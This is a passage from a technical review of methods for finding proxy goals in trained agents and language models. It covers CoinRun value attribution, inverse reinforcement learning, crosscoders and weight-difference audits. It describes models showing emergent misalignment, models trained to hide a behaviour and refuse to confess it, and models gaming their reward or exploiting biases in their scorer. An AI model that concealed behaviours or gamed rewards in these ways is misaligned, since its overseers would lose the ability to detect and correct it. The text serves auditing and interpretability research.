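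In Heist, the game the keys-and-chests maze is based on, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks on the way to a gem. In a maze with no locks, where it could have walked straight to the gem, a trained agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. The same channels in its network responded to every key and to the gem, at different strengths, though the researchers had expected separate features for each target. Adding one constant to all the activations in a layer switched the agent to the green key 94% of the time.

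Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set the activations in some regions to zero, the agent went elsewhere every time. The researchers also trained five sparse autoencoders for each of two layers, but the features behaved much like the original channels and did not reveal this mechanism. They found it by plotting average activations over whole episodes. A search that checks only which features are active would miss a target encoded in how strongly they are active.

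The closest example of an unforeseen habit comes from Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026). In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a large language model to play the board game Diplomacy, with a small reward for each message sent during certain phases. They ranked features by how steadily their activity rose or fell during training. One of the features was for sending duplicate messages, which the reward explains. While following this up by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, for which it got no reward. A keyword search confirmed both habits.

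This is a real discovery, but the dictionary belonged to a different model that was reading transcripts of the games, so its features describe the agent's text and can't show what inside the agent caused it. A person also had to notice the diary entries. Other features were less useful to people. When volunteers had to tell early training from late, a description of the agent's switching into foreign languages lowered their accuracy by 28 percentage points, partly because several samples contained no such switch.

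### A habit with no object in view

The proxy in CoinRun is harder to find than any of these, because "move right" is not tied to anything on the screen. We can predict how well the method would work here from its parts, but this is not an experimental result.

The loss penalizes every active feature but not the decoder's constant offset. If the habit adds the same amount to the score for "right" on every frame, the loss is therefore lowest when the offset reconstructs that push, and the habit won't appear in the list of features. Preprocessing can also hide a constant habit. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues found that a shared offset made up 88 to 95% of the length of every activation in π0.5, and they subtracted the average before training. That was sensible for detecting failures, but it would also have removed any constant habit. A search for goals should include the offset alongside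 the features and calculate its effect on each action.

In practice the agent also jumps and dodges, so ordinary features would probably capture some of its habit of moving right. The Sokoban and robot results suggest that dictionaries can represent upcoming movements when those movements vary. Ranking features by their effect on the action output could then put a "move right" feature at the top.

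The label might still be wrong. Someone who sees only the frames that activate the feature most would see a character on open ground and could easily label the feature "open ground". Showing the labeller the agent's next few actions as well would help. A loss that favours features that predict actions, like the one Tan and colleagues used, might also help.

Even a correct label would not identify the agent's goal, because a coin-seeking agent could have the same "move right" feature, active on the same training levels. A sparse-feature search can propose "moves right" as a candidate objective, but the agent must be tested on other levels to show whether the movement depends on the coin.

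### Features that split, merge or disappear

Paulo and Belrose describe two known problems with the features in a dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A general feature may also fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, so that a feature for "starts with the letter L" does not activate on the word "lion". A goal such as "collect keys" could be divided among features for keys of different colours, each too weak to rank high.

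In CoinRun, the dictionary may merge the coin and the end wall into one feature because they nearly always appear together in training. Suppose each has strength 1 and their directions are at right angles. Representing them with two features gives a sparsity penalty of 2, while using one feature that points between them gives a penalty of only √2. The loss therefore favours merging the intended goal and the proxy, which would hide the distinction the search is meant to find. Keeping them separate would require training the dictionary on levels where the coin and the wall appear separately.

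The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations with different starting weights and matched their features by similarity. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features from Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller model, with nine dictionaries of about 32,000 features each, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another run was unrelated. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries overlapped less, so simply scaling up does not solve the problem.

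Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the most detailed reply. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features were active less often and mostly tracked surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

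Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided it differently, so they were not random noise. This is reassuring if the aim is to describe what a network mostly does, but less so if the aim is to find a rare goal, because the test measured average effects on ordinary text. A feature for such a goal could easily be unstable, like the narrower political features in Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary.

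Ahmed and colleagues report better agreement, with 81 to 83% of OpenVLA's named features shared between two random starts. But the named features are only those that matched a list of familiar concepts, so this figure is weak evidence about the thousands that did not.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a fix. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. For a goal search, it may be better to keep the unstable features when pooling the runs, and to test the region they share as a single item by pushing the agent's activations along it and watching what the agent does.

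## Reading goals from value functions and inferred rewards

A sparse dictionary lists what an agent detects but does not show which of those things matter to the agent. Many agents have a value function that predicts future reward, and anything that raises this prediction is a candidate for the agent's goal. Researchers can also infer a reward from the agent's behavior alone.

### Tracing a prediction back to features

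Attribution splits one output of a network into contributions from its parts. Let A(x) be the activations of a hidden layer for the input x, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a value estimate, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The simplest attribution multiplies each activation by the gradient of F with respect to it. This can mislead. If the estimate has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient is close to zero even for the feature that produced the rise. A method called integrated gradients instead scales the activations up from zero and averages the gradient along the way:

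$$\text{attr}(x) = A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla_a F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The results add up exactly to V(x) − F(0), so each activation gets a share of the prediction. Positive shares raised the estimate and negative ones lowered it.

An image layer has thousands of activations, one for each channel at each position, so researchers compress the attributions with non-negative matrix factorization. They collect attributions from a few thousand observations in a matrix M, with one row per position in each observation and one column per channel. They then approximate M as the product WH of two much smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of H is a feature, a weighted mix of channels, and W gives its strength at each position. Attributions can be negative, so their positive and negative parts go into M as separate rows.

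Researchers could run the same factorization on the activations, but using attributions favours features that affect the value estimate over features that are merely active. This partly ranks the features for a goal search.

### What attribution found in a CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers applied this method to an agent that had trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about 2 billion steps. The agent has no memory and sees one small picture at a time. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly discounted for delay. The readable features were concentrated in the third of the network's five image layers. They included features for coins, which usually raised the estimate, and for buzzsaws and enemies moving left, which usually lowered it.

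The researchers also looked for large errors in the value estimate. For each step, they calculated how much better or worse the agent's action had turned out than the value function predicted, and examined the extremes. At one such step, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the agent itself, crouching against a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. This kind of search finds errors that nobody guessed in advance, but it would miss the CoinRun proxy, because a value function that tracks the end of the level makes accurate predictions on ordinary levels.

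To check that the features mattered, the team edited the network. If v is a feature's direction, multiplying activations by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves the rest alone. The team built this step into the weights of the next layer, then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

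| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The edits had the effects the labels predicted and few others, which is strong evidence that the agent uses these features to avoid hazards. But the edits only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the team made buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, more than the edited agent did with buzzsaws visible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

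Both edits concerned hazards. Removing the coin feature would have revealed more about the agent's goal. If the agent had still finished ordinary levels without that feature, the researchers would have had reason to doubt that it was seeking coins, even if they had never thought to move the coin.

The team then trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two researchers judged how interpretable each agent's features were. Averaged over both judges and two agents per setting, about 20% of features were interpretable with 100 training levels, 14% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000 and 84% with 100,000. Over the same range, the agents went from completing about 63% of unseen levels to 99%. The scores are noisy: for one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The judges were also not fully blind to the number of training levels, and they stopped scoring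 once the trend seemed clear.

The researchers suggested that interpretable features form only where the training data vary enough, though they called the idea highly unproven. If they're right, features will be hardest to read where proxy goals arise, because proxy goals also come from a lack of variation in training. CoinRun, for example, varies the layout of its levels but never separates the coin from the end of the level, so training puts little pressure on the network to form a clean feature for each.

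### The coin feature and the moved coin

Value attribution on ordinary levels suggested the intended goal, but the agent was pursuing a proxy. Someone who had only the 2020 attributions would probably have concluded that the agent wanted coins. When the team that designed the moved-coin levels later ran the same published network on them, the agent went past the coin to the end of the level, as their own agents had.

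The 2020 analysis hinted at the problem. Some attributions had the wrong sign, and the researchers suspected this was due to correlations in the levels, such as coins and long walls both appearing at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All of these give the same predictions in training. Attribution shows which split a network uses on familiar levels, but that doesn't determine where the agent will go when the coin and the wall are apart. The "coin" feature also responded strongly to a marker in the corner of the image when the marker showed the agent running right at full speed.

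In 2021, the moved-coin team repeated the attribution on levels with the coin in random places. The coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. When they recomputed the features from these levels, none detected coins independently of their surroundings, and some mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team considered the features inconclusive. They found a plot of the value estimate over one episode clearer, because the estimate rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than in response to the coin.

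One of the 2020 researchers pointed out in a comment that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to select the features and to measure their attribution, which can distort any search. A coin feature that had become weaker on those levels might not have been selected, and would then have seemed to have no influence. The remedy was to select the features on ordinary levels and measure their attribution on the moved-coin levels. The commenter also noted that attribution may fall either because the feature responds less to a coin in an odd place or because the later layers give it less weight. The moved-coin levels also came from a later version of the game that lacks the corner marker, so the network faced more than one change.

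The comment also included a warning that labels based on the examples that activate a feature most can mislead, because those examples can exaggerate a slight preference. Every top example for one of the 2020 features contained a buzzsaw, but the network often used that feature for platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a coin and found no discernible difference. Because this comparison needed no feature selection, it is better evidence about the value function, though it comes from their own agents. They cautioned that their maps of influential pixels did not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

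### Why a value function and a policy can differ

These agents don't consult the value estimate when they act. Its influence on the policy comes during training, when the algorithm uses it to judge each action. In its simplest form, the judgement is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where r is the reward received, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and s is the state before or after the action. A positive δ makes the action more likely in future.

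Suppose V rises whenever a coin comes into view. The move that brought the coin into view then gets a positive δ, and in training that move is nearly always to the right. The policy could learn "approach the coin" from this signal, but "go right" works just as well and is simpler. The value function, however, is trained to predict success, and a coin on the screen is a strong sign that the agent is about to succeed. The value function can therefore track coins while the policy does not respond to them.

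Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured such differences on Procgen, the suite of games that includes a version of CoinRun. They compared agents that use one shared network for policy and value with agents that have a separate network for each. Compared with the shared network, the separate value network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in and 48% less about which action had led from one moment to the next. The separate policy network held 20% less information about the level and 23% more about the action.

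Their example of an assembly-line inspector shows why. The inspector accepts or rejects each part, so an ideal policy needs only two internal states, "accept" and "reject". A value function must also track how many parts are left, because that affects the remaining reward. The CoinRun agents share most of their network between the policy and the value function, so the figures for separate networks may overstate the difference for these agents.

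A search based on the value function returns whatever predicted reward in training. That can include the intended goal, a proxy, or a landmark that the policy never seeks.

### Editing the state and probing for value

Researchers can also study a value function without looking inside it, by changing one thing in the agent's situation and checking whether the estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. A person first predicts how the value estimates should rank. For example, a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe should rank highest, because the agent can't mine diamonds without the pickaxe. The value function gave the expected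 order in 95.61% of the states tested.

This method tests hypotheses that someone already has, but one of their findings began with an open-ended look at the data. When they plotted the value estimate over an episode, it fell quickly to near zero and stayed there, even though the agent has no memory for tracking its progress. After looking at frames along the curve, they suspected that the value function was using the agent's inventory as a clue. They then swapped inventories between early and late states, and in 89.1% of pairs the late inventory lowered the estimate in both states. The value function was using carried items as a proxy for rewards already collected, since the two go together in ordinary play, but the policy need not pursue that proxy.

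The value estimates also helped to explain why the agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 episodes by entering lava. Just before it did so, the estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly always low. Losing health reduces the reward but entering lava carries no penalty, so the agent was responding to a flaw in the reward. Adding a penalty of 2 points for death stopped the behaviour. A proxy goal would need a different remedy, because it can arise even when the reward is correct.

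Other networks have no value output to read, so researchers train probes to extract one. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to do this without labels for the two-player game Pong in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*. A position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other, so they trained a probe to give opposite numbers for the two players' views of the same moment, with an extra term to stop it answering zero to both. The probe found the value in late layers of the value network, but in the policy network it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both properties also reverse between the two players, so they meet the requirement equally well. A probe trained with labels from the value function did find value information in the policy network. The work was exploratory and reported no accuracy figures, but it illustrates a problem with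 training probes without labels, since several properties will often meet the training requirement.

A model may not act on a value even when a probe can read it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied language models that navigate a small grid or shop on a simulated website. In the grid, they trained probes to rank the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal. Depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the agent picked a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of states. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. Steering worked better with a direction learned from how activations naturally shift when the values of the options differ. It raised the smallest model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%.

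Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a problem correctly, and found that the probes needed fewer than 1% of the units in a layer. Zeroing the top 1% of units in a single layer cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged across the four layers they tried, while zeroing random units left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that the chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, so the drop in accuracy may not come specifically from losing value information.

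Both teams trained their probes on a reward they had chosen. If a model pursues a proxy that matches that reward in the probe's training data, the probe will still seem to detect the intended goal.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give the classical objective:

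$$\max_{R}\,\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E, R) - J(\pi, R)$$

J is a policy's expected total reward, and π_E is the observed policy, usually called the expert. For each candidate reward R, the inner step finds the alternative policy with the highest J. The outer step then searches for a reward under which no alternative has a higher J than the expert.

The ambiguity follows from the formula. The rival could be the expert itself, which makes the difference zero, so the inner minimum is never above zero. Every reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal reaches that limit, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Practical methods have to add a constraint to choose among these rewards, such as a required margin between good and bad behaviour or a fixed set of features.

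Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward as a weighted sum of the values in a model's internal representation of a text, adjusting the weights so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text. The reconstructed rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

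This is weaker evidence of discovery than it looks, because the training sentences came from a collection already labelled toxic or non-toxic, so the difference to look for was specified in advance. Finding an unknown goal would require using the method to identify how ordinary outputs from before and after training differ.

The team also saved 60 different rewards, one after each round of fitting. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because it offers several interpretations of human preferences.

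### Why more data may not settle the reward

Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction between two causes of ambiguity in inferred rewards. Representational unidentifiability, which is mostly harmless, occurs when rewards differ only in ways that never change which policy is better, such as their scale. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two rewards agree in every situation anyone has observed but make different behaviour optimal elsewhere. A proxy goal is ambiguous in this second way.

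Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to make the ambiguity measurable by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(o), for an output o. The probability that the trained model's output o⁺ is preferable to the untrained model's output o⁻ is

$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))\big)$$

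where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant. They start with a broad distribution over the weights θ and update it over several rounds of data. If the distribution narrows, they take this as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

This could go wrong in CoinRun, for example, if the features "coin" and "end wall" always appear together in the data. The probability then depends only on the sum of their weights. More data will pin down the sum, so the distribution as a whole narrows, but the difference between the weights, which distinguishes a coin-seeker from a wall-seeker, stays as uncertain as it was at the start. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues also treat the weights as independent. In this example, that would make the method increasingly confident about each weight, even though the data had determined only their sum.

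*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the pairs of outputs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. This should make better use of the data, but no pair in the CoinRun example would separate the coin from the wall. *IR³* (2026) addresses a different problem, that inferred rewards are hard to read. It breaks the reward into interpretable features to look for signs that a model is exploiting flaws in its training reward.

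Sapora and colleagues make the reward readable from the start by having a language model write it as Python code. The language model sees examples of expert behaviour and proposes several short programs that take a state and return a number. The method scores each program by how well it gives high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to others. It then shows the language model the states a program misjudged, asks for a revision, and keeps the best versions. On 20 grid-world tasks, eight expert runs per task were enough to separate expert states from others perfectly in new data.

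This method can suggest candidate goals without anyone having to list possible rewards by hand. For example, a program that checks whether the agent is at the right-hand edge is a candidate goal. But an inferred reward can fit the examples perfectly and still differ from the original. On a task that involves opening a matching door, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true one. The inferred reward may have specified the right goal but given too little guidance along the way, a problem Sapora and colleagues found on another task. The method also works poorly on raw images, so for CoinRun it would probably need access to the game's internal state.

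Sapora and colleagues keep only the best program at the end. Someone looking for a proxy should keep every program that ties for first place, because "touched the coin" and "reached the end" would have identical scores on ordinary CoinRun levels. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that does something similar. It trained on levels with the coin at the end, then continued learning on moved-coin levels without any information about reward, and produced two candidate rewards for a person to choose between. Because these candidates came from training a new agent, they show what the original reward could have meant but can't reveal which of the two an existing agent is pursuing.

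## Comparing a model with a reference model

A reward inferred from one agent's behaviour has to account for everything the agent does, and most of that is ordinary competence. Researchers can narrow the search by comparing the agent with a reference model that they have reason to think lacks the proxy goal, then examining only the differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken liken this procedure, called model diffing, to version control, which lets programmers read only the lines of a program that changed.

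The usual comparison is between a language model before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that fine-tuning should change only a limited part of the network, because it normally takes far less computing power than the original training, which gave the model most of its knowledge and internal mechanisms. The list of differences between the two models should therefore be short.

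The comparison also changes how candidates rank. A feature that is active on every input looks unremarkable in a dictionary, but it stands out if it is missing from the reference model.

### Subtracting average activations

The simplest comparison needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations halfway through each network. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each of the first five token positions j, the team averaged the difference over all N texts:

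$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\right)$$

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so any shift that remains in the average is present even on unrelated input.

To turn this vector into words, the team inserted it into the model during a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens it predicted. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations as it wrote. One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its predicted tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by mentioning "cat coffee".

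The team then gave the readouts and some steered answers to an agent built on GPT-5, which knew nothing about the fine-tuning and could send five further prompts to both models. Across 33 models with planted behaviours, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. The best agent without the readouts did so in 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. This standard was loose, since naming the topic was enough for a model with planted false facts about baking. The agent with readouts scored at least 4 out of 5, which required specific details, on 30% of the models.

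The average difference between the two models could help find a proxy like the CoinRun agent's, because it would preserve a constant push to the right, which a sparse dictionary might leave in its offset. But the average combines every constant change into a single vector, and it is easier to identify a topic from that vector than a goal.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

A sparse autoencoder can split the difference between two models into separate features. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

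Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, learned from some of GPT-4o's original training text. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers while the model remained coherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour.

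The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Several others track sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. In their explanation, GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during its original training. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. This has the structure of a proxy goal, because "give bad car advice" and "be someone who would give bad car advice" lead to the same behavior on the training data and different behavior elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the explanation with persona directions extracted before any misaligned model was trained, so the directions can't be a by-product of the misalignment.

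Wang and colleagues already knew about the misbehaviour and used questions that elicit it both to rank the features and to test them. When they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas still came in the top 100. That ranking needs no prior guess, but they did not repeat the steering step without a known misbehaviour to measure. Someone who didn't know about the misbehaviour would have to read about 100 labels and decide which ones mattered. Wang and colleagues also note that the fine-tuning was brief and had a conspicuous effect, so the persona was likely to be among the largest changes.

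The feature's activation gave some warning of problems that the main test missed. It rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive.

Reinforcement learning can change a model less dramatically. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked one fixed dictionary through such training. Format features grew stronger and content features weaker. In one heavily trained run, answers to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only an answer tag.

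### Crosscoders

A dictionary learned from the original model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. For each input x it computes a single sparse code f(x), then rebuilds each model's activations with that model's own set of directions:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

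The original version of the method minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat{h}^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

The directions can have any length here, so a feature that is useless for one model should end up with a direction of nearly zero length in that model. The relative norm measures this:

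$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A value near 1 indicates that a feature is exclusive to the chat model, a value near 0 that it is exclusive to the base model, and a value near 0.5 that both models share it. Minder and colleagues applied the method to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that appeared to be exclusive to the chat model.

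Most of the apparent exclusives were not exclusive to one model. The sparsity penalty can produce false exclusives in two ways, the first of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, the penalty weight λ is 0.8, and the code is 1 whenever the concept is present. The loss is lowest when each model's direction is 0.4 shorter than the concept's strength in that model, or zero if the strength is below 0.4. The chat direction therefore gets length 0.6 and the base direction gets zero. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept is almost a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

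Minder and colleagues call the other fault latent decoupling. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the concept is represented by one shared feature or by a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always activate together. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature. They found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

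To detect false exclusives, they took each chat-only feature and asked how well its chat direction could explain the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

They divided this number by the equivalent number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

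The fix, called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active across a batch of inputs. The limit discourages duplicates, because a pair takes two places where one would do, and it doesn't push weak directions to zero. With BatchTopK, most of the exclusive features passed the test. They included features for false statements by the user, for questions about the model's own emotions, and for several reasons to refuse a request.

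Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features affected behaviour. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features with the highest relative norm closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the old penalty, the relative norm did not identify the more important half. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that even the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour as the part it captured.

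A feature that passes these tests may still not be new. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that dictionary methods can't distinguish this from fine-tuning adding a new concept. They recommend treating exclusive features as hypotheses. Using a crosscoder can also change the behavior being studied. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools with the model it came from. Replacing the trained model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's rate of correct tool use from 19% to 50.1%, averaged over 48 crosscoders.

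### Small changes and unrelated models

A crosscoder spends most of its capacity on what the two models share, because that accounts for most of the activations. A narrow fine-tune may change very little, so its features add almost nothing to the reconstruction and can fail to appear. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that makes the dictionary predict the difference itself:

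$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(x) = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big) - \sum_{j\in U} f_j(x)\,\big(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

The first bracket is the actual difference between the two models' activations, and the sum is the difference the dictionary predicts. The sum runs only over U, the features not set aside as shared, so the shared features can't account for the difference. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer ordinary prompts and ran all the answers through both models. This concentrates the data where fine-tuning has an effect.

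For each of ten models with planted behaviours, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms, steered with them, and read the text that activated them most. In all ten models, they found a feature that controlled or clearly reflected the planted behaviour. An earlier crosscoder variant succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. The cat-loving model was the weakest success, because steering the base model with its feature produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. The researchers knew each behaviour when they judged whether a feature matched it, so the test was easier than a blind search.

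In a control comparing two identical copies of a Llama model, the relative norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show a difference where there was none. A harder control would compare a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy, because in practice the two models always differ somehow.

Models from different developers pose another problem because they split text into different tokens and represent the same concept along unrelated directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken aligned the text and reserved some features for a single model by fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. On Llama and Qwen, the standard crosscoder found a single broad feature for alignment with the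 Chinese Communist Party and missed the narrower political features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken scored exclusivity with a method that bypasses the dictionary. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, steered both models, and had a language model rate how similar the results were. The political features got the highest exclusivity score. This means that Llama has no matching direction that produces the same behaviour, not that it lacks the concept of Communist Party narratives.

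### Comparing weights

Both activations and outputs depend on which inputs a researcher chooses. The change in the weights does not, which is an advantage when nobody knows which inputs would bring out the goal. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition writes the change as a sum of simple parts in order of strength:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

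Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes using the strongest output directions to monitor and steer a fine-tuned model.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the strongest part of each matrix of weight differences and discards the rest. The researchers tested this on the 56 models of AuditBench, each trained to have one hidden behaviour and then trained not to confess it. They guessed that the strongest part would carry the behaviour and the weaker parts the concealment. They added only the strongest parts to the original model, asked it 15 questions that invited confession, and had GPT-5 propose ten possible behaviours from the answers. A proposal matched the hidden behaviour in 85–98% of attempts for models that had learned it from documents describing it, but in 18–38% for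 models that had learned it from example conversations.

The gap probably comes from how the models learned. Documents state the behaviour in words, so the model can repeat the description. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%. A proxy goal picked up from rewards is closer to the conversation-trained case, because nothing in the training describes it. The method also failed on a model trained to exploit 52 different biases in the system that scored its answers. Keeping one part per matrix revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed only three biases. The researchers say their explanation of what each part encodes is unverified.

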